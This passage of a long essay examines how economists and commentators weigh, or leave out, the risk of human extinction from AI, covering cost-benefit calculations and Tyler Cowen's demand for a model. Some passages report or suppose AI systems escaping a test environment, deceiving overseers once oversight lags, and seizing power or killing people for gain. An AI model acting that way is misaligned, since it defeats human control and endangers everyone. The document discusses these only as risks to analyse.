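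On 19 September Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, published *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026), a post that consists almost entirely of a quotation from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson believes that the "Singularity", a period of runaway technological change, has already begun and that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. Tabarrok adds no comment, so readers can't tell how much of Aaronson's alarm he shares.

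On 25 September, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls leading economists, published Duncan Weldon's column *AI Risks* (2026) on its Forum. Weldon explains P(doom) and remarks that cynics can see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares. He then turns to other risks that he thinks few people can safely ignore, "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not": overpriced shares, companies that finance one another in circles, and an economy that depends too heavily on one industry. The largest cloud companies expect to invest about $800 billion this year. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment in the United States will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028.

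These financial dangers are real, but whether they matter more than extinction depends on how likely extinction is, which Weldon leaves open. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is $34 trillion counting only American lives, more than a year's US GDP. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected loss is $34 billion, and a stock market crash is probably the larger worry.

Cowen had written about the AI boom in The Free Press that summer, after an AI-focused hedge fund lost $35 billion in two weeks. When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". He compares a possible AI crash to the dot-com crash, after which Amazon and Google kept growing. He expects AI to change the world, so he can't be leaving out the probability of disaster because he thinks AI is unimportant. In *Human life in a post AGI world talk*, he predicts that people will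 have to rebuild all human institutions, the most ambitious task they have ever undertaken.

In October, Daron Acemoglu began a series of seven public questions about AI by asking whether the danger comes from superintelligence or from "distorted intelligence". In his view, companies may be training systems that pursue goals on their own but lack the broad, well-adapted intelligence that people have. He argues that the right regulations depend on which kind of danger it is. This is a sensible first step, but regulators would still need to know how large the danger is before they could decide how much to spend on reducing it. Acemoglu's question leaves out how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do, though his model with Todd Lensman specifies both. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the seven questions with Gans's replies.

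### Wolfers counts the zeros

Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, made the most direct use of the tools after the controversy. On 23 September he presented a version of Jones's calculation in his newsletter, under the title "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?" Five days later, in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) answered a question from his producer, who said that so much of the American economy now depends on AI that slowing it down might mean losing an enormous bet, and asked whether he was willing to lose it.

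He answered that people should become more comfortable with the idea. All the money invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, whereas he would measure the possible costs and benefits of very powerful AI in "quadrillions or quintillions of dollars". Losses of a few trillion are too small to matter by comparison. He says he usually tells others to calm down, and he doesn't predict whether a catastrophe will happen.

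At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and those of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. A quintillion dollars is the value of 100 billion lives, about 12 times the world's population, so Wolfers would have to include future generations to reach that figure by counting lives lost.

The second newsletter gives no probability, but we can calculate a break-even point. If a slowdown made $1 trillion of investment worthless, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,400, to be worth that loss to Americans now alive. Someone who accepts Jones's 1% risk would need to believe that the slowdown would remove about 3% of it.

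But investors' losses are only part of what a slowdown would cost. Suppose AI would raise annual consumption growth from 2% to 10%, and a slowdown delays this by one year. Americans now consume about $20 trillion a year, so they would lose about $1.6 trillion of consumption in the first year and remain about 7% poorer than they could have been in every later year of fast growth. Wolfers recognises that AI's benefits could be as extraordinary as its harms. His comparison shows that protecting investors is a poor reason to reject a slowdown, but to show that a slowdown is worthwhile, he would have to weigh the reduction in risk against the delay in growth.

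If AI does make the economy vastly richer, he expects most of the gains in an unregulated market to go to whoever owns the scarce inputs. He thinks this would be wrong, but says his PhD gives him no special authority on that ethical question.

### What the profession as a whole thinks

The opinions of prominent writers may not be typical of economists. Sykes says in *Justin Wolfers "A Presidency for Sale"* that nearly 200 economists, including Wolfers, signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy faster than any earlier technology and that policymakers must respond just as quickly. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reported that many experts in economics and other fields had changed their expectations of how much AI might do in the near future.

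Economists who expect a rapid transformation may still disagree about extinction. A person could sign the letter out of concern about jobs, inequality or tax revenue while thinking extinction is practically impossible. Weldon's column leads up to a survey question about how worrying the scale of AI investment is, which is also a different subject from extinction. The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from AI researchers and specialist forecasters, so they can't show what a typical economist believes.

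### Whether commentary changed

The table sorts six of the pieces by the three parts of the test.

| Commentary | Probability | Loss | Comparison with costs or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen's column, November 2023 | Above zero | Extinction | Mentions Jones's, then argues against the approach |
| Pethokoukis, March 2025 | Other people's, from 0% to almost 100% | Extinction | Risk against growth, and the cost of safety |
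| Klement, on Jones's 2025 paper | Jones's | Extinction | Safety spending as a share of GDP |
| Baker, 14 September 2026 | Lower than for nuclear war | Extinction | None |
| Clark Center Forum, 25 September 2026 | Left open | Extinction | Turns to financial risks |
| Wolfers, 28 September 2026 | Left open | Quadrillions or quintillions of dollars | Money invested in AI |

In the three weeks after Coxon resigned, at least six people who write about economics for the public mentioned extinction, often more than once. Of these, only Wolfers clearly weighed the danger against the cost of avoiding it. Tim Harford, who also responded to Hubinger, reported forecasts of the probability but doubted that exchanging such numbers was a useful way to begin.

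The controversy probably explains the timing of these pieces, since most of them refer to it. It can't explain the whole change in opinion, because Leigh gave his lecture in May and Smith raised the alarm in August. The news about mathematics and the Hugging Face attack might have prompted some of this writing even if Coxon hadn't resigned.

Commentators weighed the risk more when discussing an economist's model than when reacting to the news. Cowen in 2023, Pethokoukis, Klement, Gans and Wolfers all drew on Jones, whose papers supplied a probability, a loss and a comparison they could use. Much of the public commentary on the economics of AI extinction therefore depends on Jones's work, including any mistakes in it.

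## Reasons given for leaving the tail out

Economists give several reasons for leaving the risk of extinction from AI out of their analyses, and their critics suggest others. These reasons can be justifications, which would make the omission right if they were true, or causes, which only explain why it happens. For example, "the probability is one in a trillion" would be a justification, while "no journal would print it" would be a cause. An omission can have both, since someone who ignores extinction out of habit may still be right to ignore it.

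### A probability too small to count

Nobody can analyse every imaginable disaster. An economist who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a trillion can leave it out, just as economists leave out alien invasions.

However, the probability of extinction has to be very low to justify covering smaller AI risks instead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a crash in AI shares does $1 trillion of lasting damage, an expected loss of $200 billion. If only American lives are counted, at $10 million each, extinction has the same expected loss at a probability of about 1 in 17,000. An economist who discusses the crash but omits extinction as the smaller danger should think extinction is less likely than that. The median superforecaster's estimate, the lowest of the medians in the earlier table, was about 65 times higher. Only the answers to the "1 in X" question were below the 1 in 17,000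 threshold.

The evidence is so weak that a very low estimate of the probability of catastrophe isn't irrational. If the probability were that low, it would be reason enough to leave the tail out. But none of the economists sampled in the previous section stated such a low figure as their own, so readers mostly have to guess that this is their reason.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in May 2023 on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. He had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and concluded that nobody had produced one in about 20 years of serious discussion. With Covid-19 and climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, decide whether to believe the assumptions and check the results against data. Without dismissing the worry about AI, he invited those who held it to "join the discourse of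 science". The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the passage.

The demand for a model deserves to be taken seriously because anyone who builds one has to state every step that leads to the disaster, whereas a weak step can go unnoticed in a verbal argument. Critics can also see from a model what evidence would change the conclusion.

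One reader replied with a story about ground sloths. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built a testable model in which the descendants of chimpanzees threatened the descendants of sloths, because the animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. The story shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it. But the example was chosen with hindsight, and most species that looked harmless to sloths never became a threat to them.

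Other people did build models. One commenter wrote a simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that the simulation was interesting but not evidence. A blogger took the textbook model of a market economy and gave one trader, a superintelligent AI, the option of killing everyone else and taking their goods. The AI always does at least as well by killing them. Both results follow from the modellers' assumptions, which is probably why neither model changed many minds.

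A more promising reply came from a commenter who offered $300 for a model of how much capability an AI gains from each additional unit of effort spent improving it. That relationship determines whether self-improvement accelerates or stalls. The commenter added that a model would need more work if it implied that a self-improving program should have destroyed humanity in 1982. Researchers could measure some of these quantities, so this reply comes closest to what Cowen wanted.

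The growth models by Jones and others take the probability of catastrophe as an input, so they do not meet the demand for a model of how the catastrophe would happen. They do show what a given risk would justify, and a decision-maker can use them without a model of the mechanism. Governments spend heavily on deterring nuclear war, although nobody has a tested mathematical model of how one would start. The lack of such a model for extinction would justify leaving it out only if that lack showed that the probability was tiny, which it doesn't. It is, however, a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the probability precisely.

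Some of the steps have also become observable since 2023. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which is evidence that AI systems can act outside the limits people set. People still disagree about whether any system could overpower humanity.

Cowen's own standard may have shifted. In March 2026 he announced a monograph on the rise and decline of marginalism, the method of explaining choices by small changes, and predicted that marginalism would dwindle. A passage quoted in *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a critical blog post, praises the builders of language models for succeeding while mostly ignoring the theories of linguists and philosophers. The blogger complains that a system nobody understands doesn't help people understand language. Admiring such systems seems inconsistent with asking people who worry about AI catastrophe for an explicit model.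 Cowen could answer that people test language models against data every day, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction.

### Nothing useful to buy

Even a large risk doesn't justify spending that wouldn't reduce it. Nobody has shown how to control a system much more capable than its makers. Some safety research also makes AI more useful, and so may speed up its development. Gans thinks that only a dramatic slowdown would reduce the danger from a superintelligent AI, and that such a slowdown won't happen.

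Safety research can be worth funding even if it probably won't work. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 90% chance of being useless and a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. On average it lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth $34 billion to Americans, more than the programme's cost.

The record is also too short to show that safety research is hopeless. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article from 2025, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. Researchers in a field of that size could easily have missed things that those in a larger one would find.

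Even if safety research were hopeless, all of the risk would still count against building the technology, as it does in Jones's first model, where the planner can only use AI or switch it off. Someone who wants to leave extinction out of the analysis has to believe both that money can't reduce the danger and that nobody can slow AI down.

### Precaution that is dangerous in itself

Preventing a catastrophe can require powers that are dangerous themselves. Cowen thinks people who worry about AI risk are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to guard against a risk that is far from certain, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a related point in July 2026. He was glad that no policymaker tried to steer the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power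 destroyed it (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Cowen's other worries, that China would take the lead and that the world would lose AI's help against other dangers, are also about harm that prevention could cause.

These harms are real, and some could be catastrophic. If enforcing a worldwide halt to AI required a government so powerful that it had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and this would be half as bad as extinction, the halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point to outweigh that danger. Halving a 10% risk would be enough, though the lost growth would still have to be counted, but a halt could not achieve a large enough reduction if the risk were only 1%.

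The argument therefore can't replace an estimate of the risk from AI, because its strength depends on that estimate. It also applies only to particular policies, such as a worldwide halt that might need a dangerous concentration of power, and not to a laboratory that tests AI systems. Cochrane's example is a survivable danger, and excessive caution about such dangers is easier to correct. Governments also restricted the spread of nuclear weapons, a closer parallel for a technology that might kill everyone.

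### What economists learn to see

None of these four reasons justifies leaving extinction out unless one also assumes that it is very unlikely or that every precaution would barely help. Habit may explain more of the omission than these reasons do.

Economists mostly study small changes, such as the effect of raising a tax by one percentage point. In the column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished, Cowen recommended the same approach for AI. This approach works well for choosing between safety projects, but badly for deciding whether the whole technology is worth its risk or how much of national income to spend on protection, because those changes are too large for approximations that assume small ones.

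Jones wrote that the question of how much to spend "at first struck me as too open-ended" for standard economics, as DT Next reports. The comparison with Covid-19 showed him how to approach it. The tools were available, but even Jones, who had already written about AI and extinction, needed a precedent before he saw how to use them. Other economists have probably found the question too open-ended and gone no further.

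In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that textbook economic ideas, though excellent for most purposes, mislead people about future AI. His first example is the division between labour, meaning people who work, and capital, meaning the machines they work with. An AI that could do any job, found companies and copy itself would not fit either category. An economist who thinks of it as capital will picture a better tool and overlook the possibility that it could seize power.

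A reader objected that most economists, like most other academics, doubt that AI will soon have such abilities, and that they aren't confused about categories. Cowen, for example, has written that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly one in capital and partly one in productivity, and that none of these describes it well. Byrnes answered that he is criticising economists who never think of human-level AI, not those who consider it and then reject it. Testing his theory would require comparing economists with equally clever people in other fields, which nobody seems to have done.

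In a February 2026 article for Project Syndicate, Charles Ferguson, a technology investor who directed a documentary about the 2008 financial crisis, accuses economists of treating everything as a smooth market adjustment. He says they expect gradual gains in productivity and dismiss extreme scenarios, good or bad. He adds that many prominent economists took money from banks before 2008, when much of the profession defended deregulation.

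The financial crisis is a fair example of economists neglecting a tail risk, but it is not evidence about AI, and Ferguson doesn't examine any economist's work on AI. He has also invested in Nvidia, six AI venture funds and many start-ups, so by his own standard readers should be a little wary when he says that economists underestimate the technology.

### Doubts about the timing and the messengers

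Analysing the dangers of superintelligence can seem pointless if it is a century away. Jakub Growiec, co-author of the paper on P(doom), observes that economists' mental models usually include only slow and gradual effects.

This doubt could partly justify giving extinction less attention. At a 2% discount rate, removing a 1% risk that lies 50 years away is worth about $37,000 to each person then alive, compared with $100,000 if the danger were immediate. That is a large reduction, but it doesn't justify ignoring the subject. Byrnes makes the same point by noting that people routinely discuss climate damage in 2050 or 2100.

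Commentators also commonly distrust the people who warn of catastrophe. In *The death of humanity*, an opinion article for Fortune, Messer (2026) tells readers that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Dean Baker suspected much the same of AI executives. A seller's motive is a good reason to give the seller's own claims less weight, but this applies to promises as much as to warnings, and it has no bearing on surveys of academic researchers. Messer expects "the most magical age in human history", and AI companies profit from that story too. An economist who ignores the companies' warnings because they are self-interested should also give less weight to the benefits the companies predict, which would make any given risk harder to justify.

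### What journals accept

Academic economists write for journals, and Growiec calls publishing on transformative AI "a nightmare". He says reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and editors prefer to play safe, so a small change to an established model is much easier to publish. By his account, journals rejected the paper on P(doom) seven times without sending it to reviewers. When a journal did send it out, a reviewer complained that the probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support.

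Cowen gives little weight to the danger partly because there is so little peer-reviewed research on it. But if reviewers reject such research because nobody has observed an extinction, the literature he asks for can't be published.

This is one disappointed author's account, and the paper has a real weakness in its subsistence level, though he reports no objection to that. Jones got a paper on the same subject into a leading journal. A more general problem is that journals are slow. The economists at a 2025 Stanford conference on transformative AI published their papers as a book through the National Bureau of Economic Research because journals might have taken years. Anton Korinek, a co-organiser, told the New York Times that there was "some urgency to get things out".

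Columnists and bloggers can publish without peer review, so the review process at journals can't directly explain why they leave the tail out. It may explain the omission indirectly, because commentators who relied on Jones had few other published models to draw on.

### Discounting and Cowen's growth ethics

A high discount rate can't explain much of the neglect if the danger is close, though economists are known for discounting the future. A catastrophe within 20 years would kill people who are alive today, and Shulman and Thornley's package of preventive measures passes a cost-benefit test even at a discount rate of 7% a year.

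Discounting explains Cowen's position least of all. His book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) argues that society should value the distant future as much as the near future. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, recorded that year, he says that the right discount rate for wellbeing, as opposed to money, is something like zero. He points out that at 5% or 7%, a nickel today can be worth more than the whole world's existence hundreds of years from now. That holds at 7%, which shrinks the $80 quadrillion value of 8 billion lives to a nickel in about 620 years.

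He concludes from this that society should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, within limits set by human rights. Small differences in growth compound, so if our ancestors had accepted growth one percentage point lower each year over the past thousand years, everyone would now be extremely poor.

A zero discount rate usually makes people more cautious about extinction, as in Jones's model, but Cowen's other beliefs weaken the case for caution. He expected humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, which makes the future at stake much smaller. He also thought technology might make life twice as good, but not a hundred times better.

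An example shows which of these beliefs matters most. Suppose that life will become twice as good over the next century without AI, and that AI would bring the whole improvement at once. Suppose also that the population stays constant and nobody discounts future welfare.

| How long humanity lasts if AI goes well | How long it lasts without AI | Highest acceptable risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | 50,000 years | 0.05% |
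| 500 years | 500 years | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 500 years | 53% |

A shorter future raises the acceptable risk a hundredfold, but only to 5%. If AI also makes civilisation last longer, the acceptable risk exceeds 50%. Cowen's optimism about AI therefore depends mainly on his belief that growth makes societies safer.

Cowen defended that belief in the interview. He argued that poor societies get conquered or can't cope with droughts, and that a stagnant United States would be less able to defend free countries or deflect an asteroid. He said growth and stability go together "at most margins". Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that raising growth from 4% to 8% would make anyone safer, and thought people already have strong incentives to pursue growth because they earn money from it. Cowen replied that the American economy was growing by only 2.7%, far below any rate that might destabilize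 it. That was a reasonable answer in 2018, but it has little bearing on AI that raises growth to 10% or 30%, a much larger change than he had in mind.

The book also has little on extinction for a more ordinary reason. Early drafts covered existential risk at much greater length, and Cowen cut that material after Richard Posner and others had published on the subject. He never rejected those ideas, but thought readers underestimated growth more than existential risk.

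Cowen's ethics don't require optimism about every new technology. When Wiblin asked him about using genetic engineering to redesign human personalities, he recommended being deeply agnostic and somewhat worried. He said a civilisation on an acceptable path should probably be "more worried than cheering" about an event that might be more important than nuclear weapons. Five years later he was just as agnostic about AI, but concluded that America should go ahead with it. His belief that nobody can stop AI may explain the difference, although he also doubted that governments would manage to regulate genetic engineering.

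### How the tail entered climate economics

Economists had been modelling climate change for well over a decade before extreme outcomes became central to the debate. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, estimated that unchecked warming would cost between 5% and 20% of consumption, now and for ever, and that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1% of output. Critics objected that the result depended on a discount rate, ρ, of only 0.1% a year, which Nicholas Stern had included solely to allow for the chance of human extinction. Weitzman then argued that Stern might be right for the wrong reason, because the case for strong action could rest on the small chance of disastrous warming rather than on a low discount rate. He developed that idea into the dismal theorem.

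Weitzman could build on three things that economists studying AI mostly lack: a physical model of how carbon dioxide warms the planet; data, including temperature records, ice cores and 22 studies of climate sensitivity; and an agreed measure of damage, the share of output lost at each temperature. He could accept his opponents' central forecast and dispute only the tail.

AI has no accepted central forecast. No equation links computing power to the probability of losing control, and there is no record of comparable events. Surveys measure different outcomes, from a $100 billion loss to the end of humanity. Sceptics and worriers therefore tend to disagree about everything at once, which is much less productive than arguing about the shape of a probability curve.

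This difference helps to explain the neglect but doesn't justify it. Climate economists had the physical model, the data and the measure of damage for years and still left out the tail. Their data also didn't cover the tail, which was the part of the distribution that mattered. The damage from extinction is in one way simpler to measure than the damage from climate change, because the value of a statistical life gives at least a rough lower estimate of the loss to people now alive.

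### Economists who say the field is changing

Economists can fairly say that they do not ignore AI in general. On 13 July 2026 Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham released a statement that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios reported that the number of signatures rose from just over 200 to nearly 2,000 within days. The signatories included Krugman, Acemoglu and Cowen. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, warned that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", which is close to Weitzman's argument about the climate.

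Growiec accepts that more economists work on transformative AI than some critics think, but still considers it a niche topic.

The statement also weakens one explanation for the neglect of extinction. If economists left out extinction only because they thought powerful AI was far away, those who now expect it within ten years should have included the risk. But the only risk the statement mentions is large-scale job displacement. The organisers kept the text short and vague to attract broad support, so some signatories may fear much worse. None of them had to take a position on extinction to sign.
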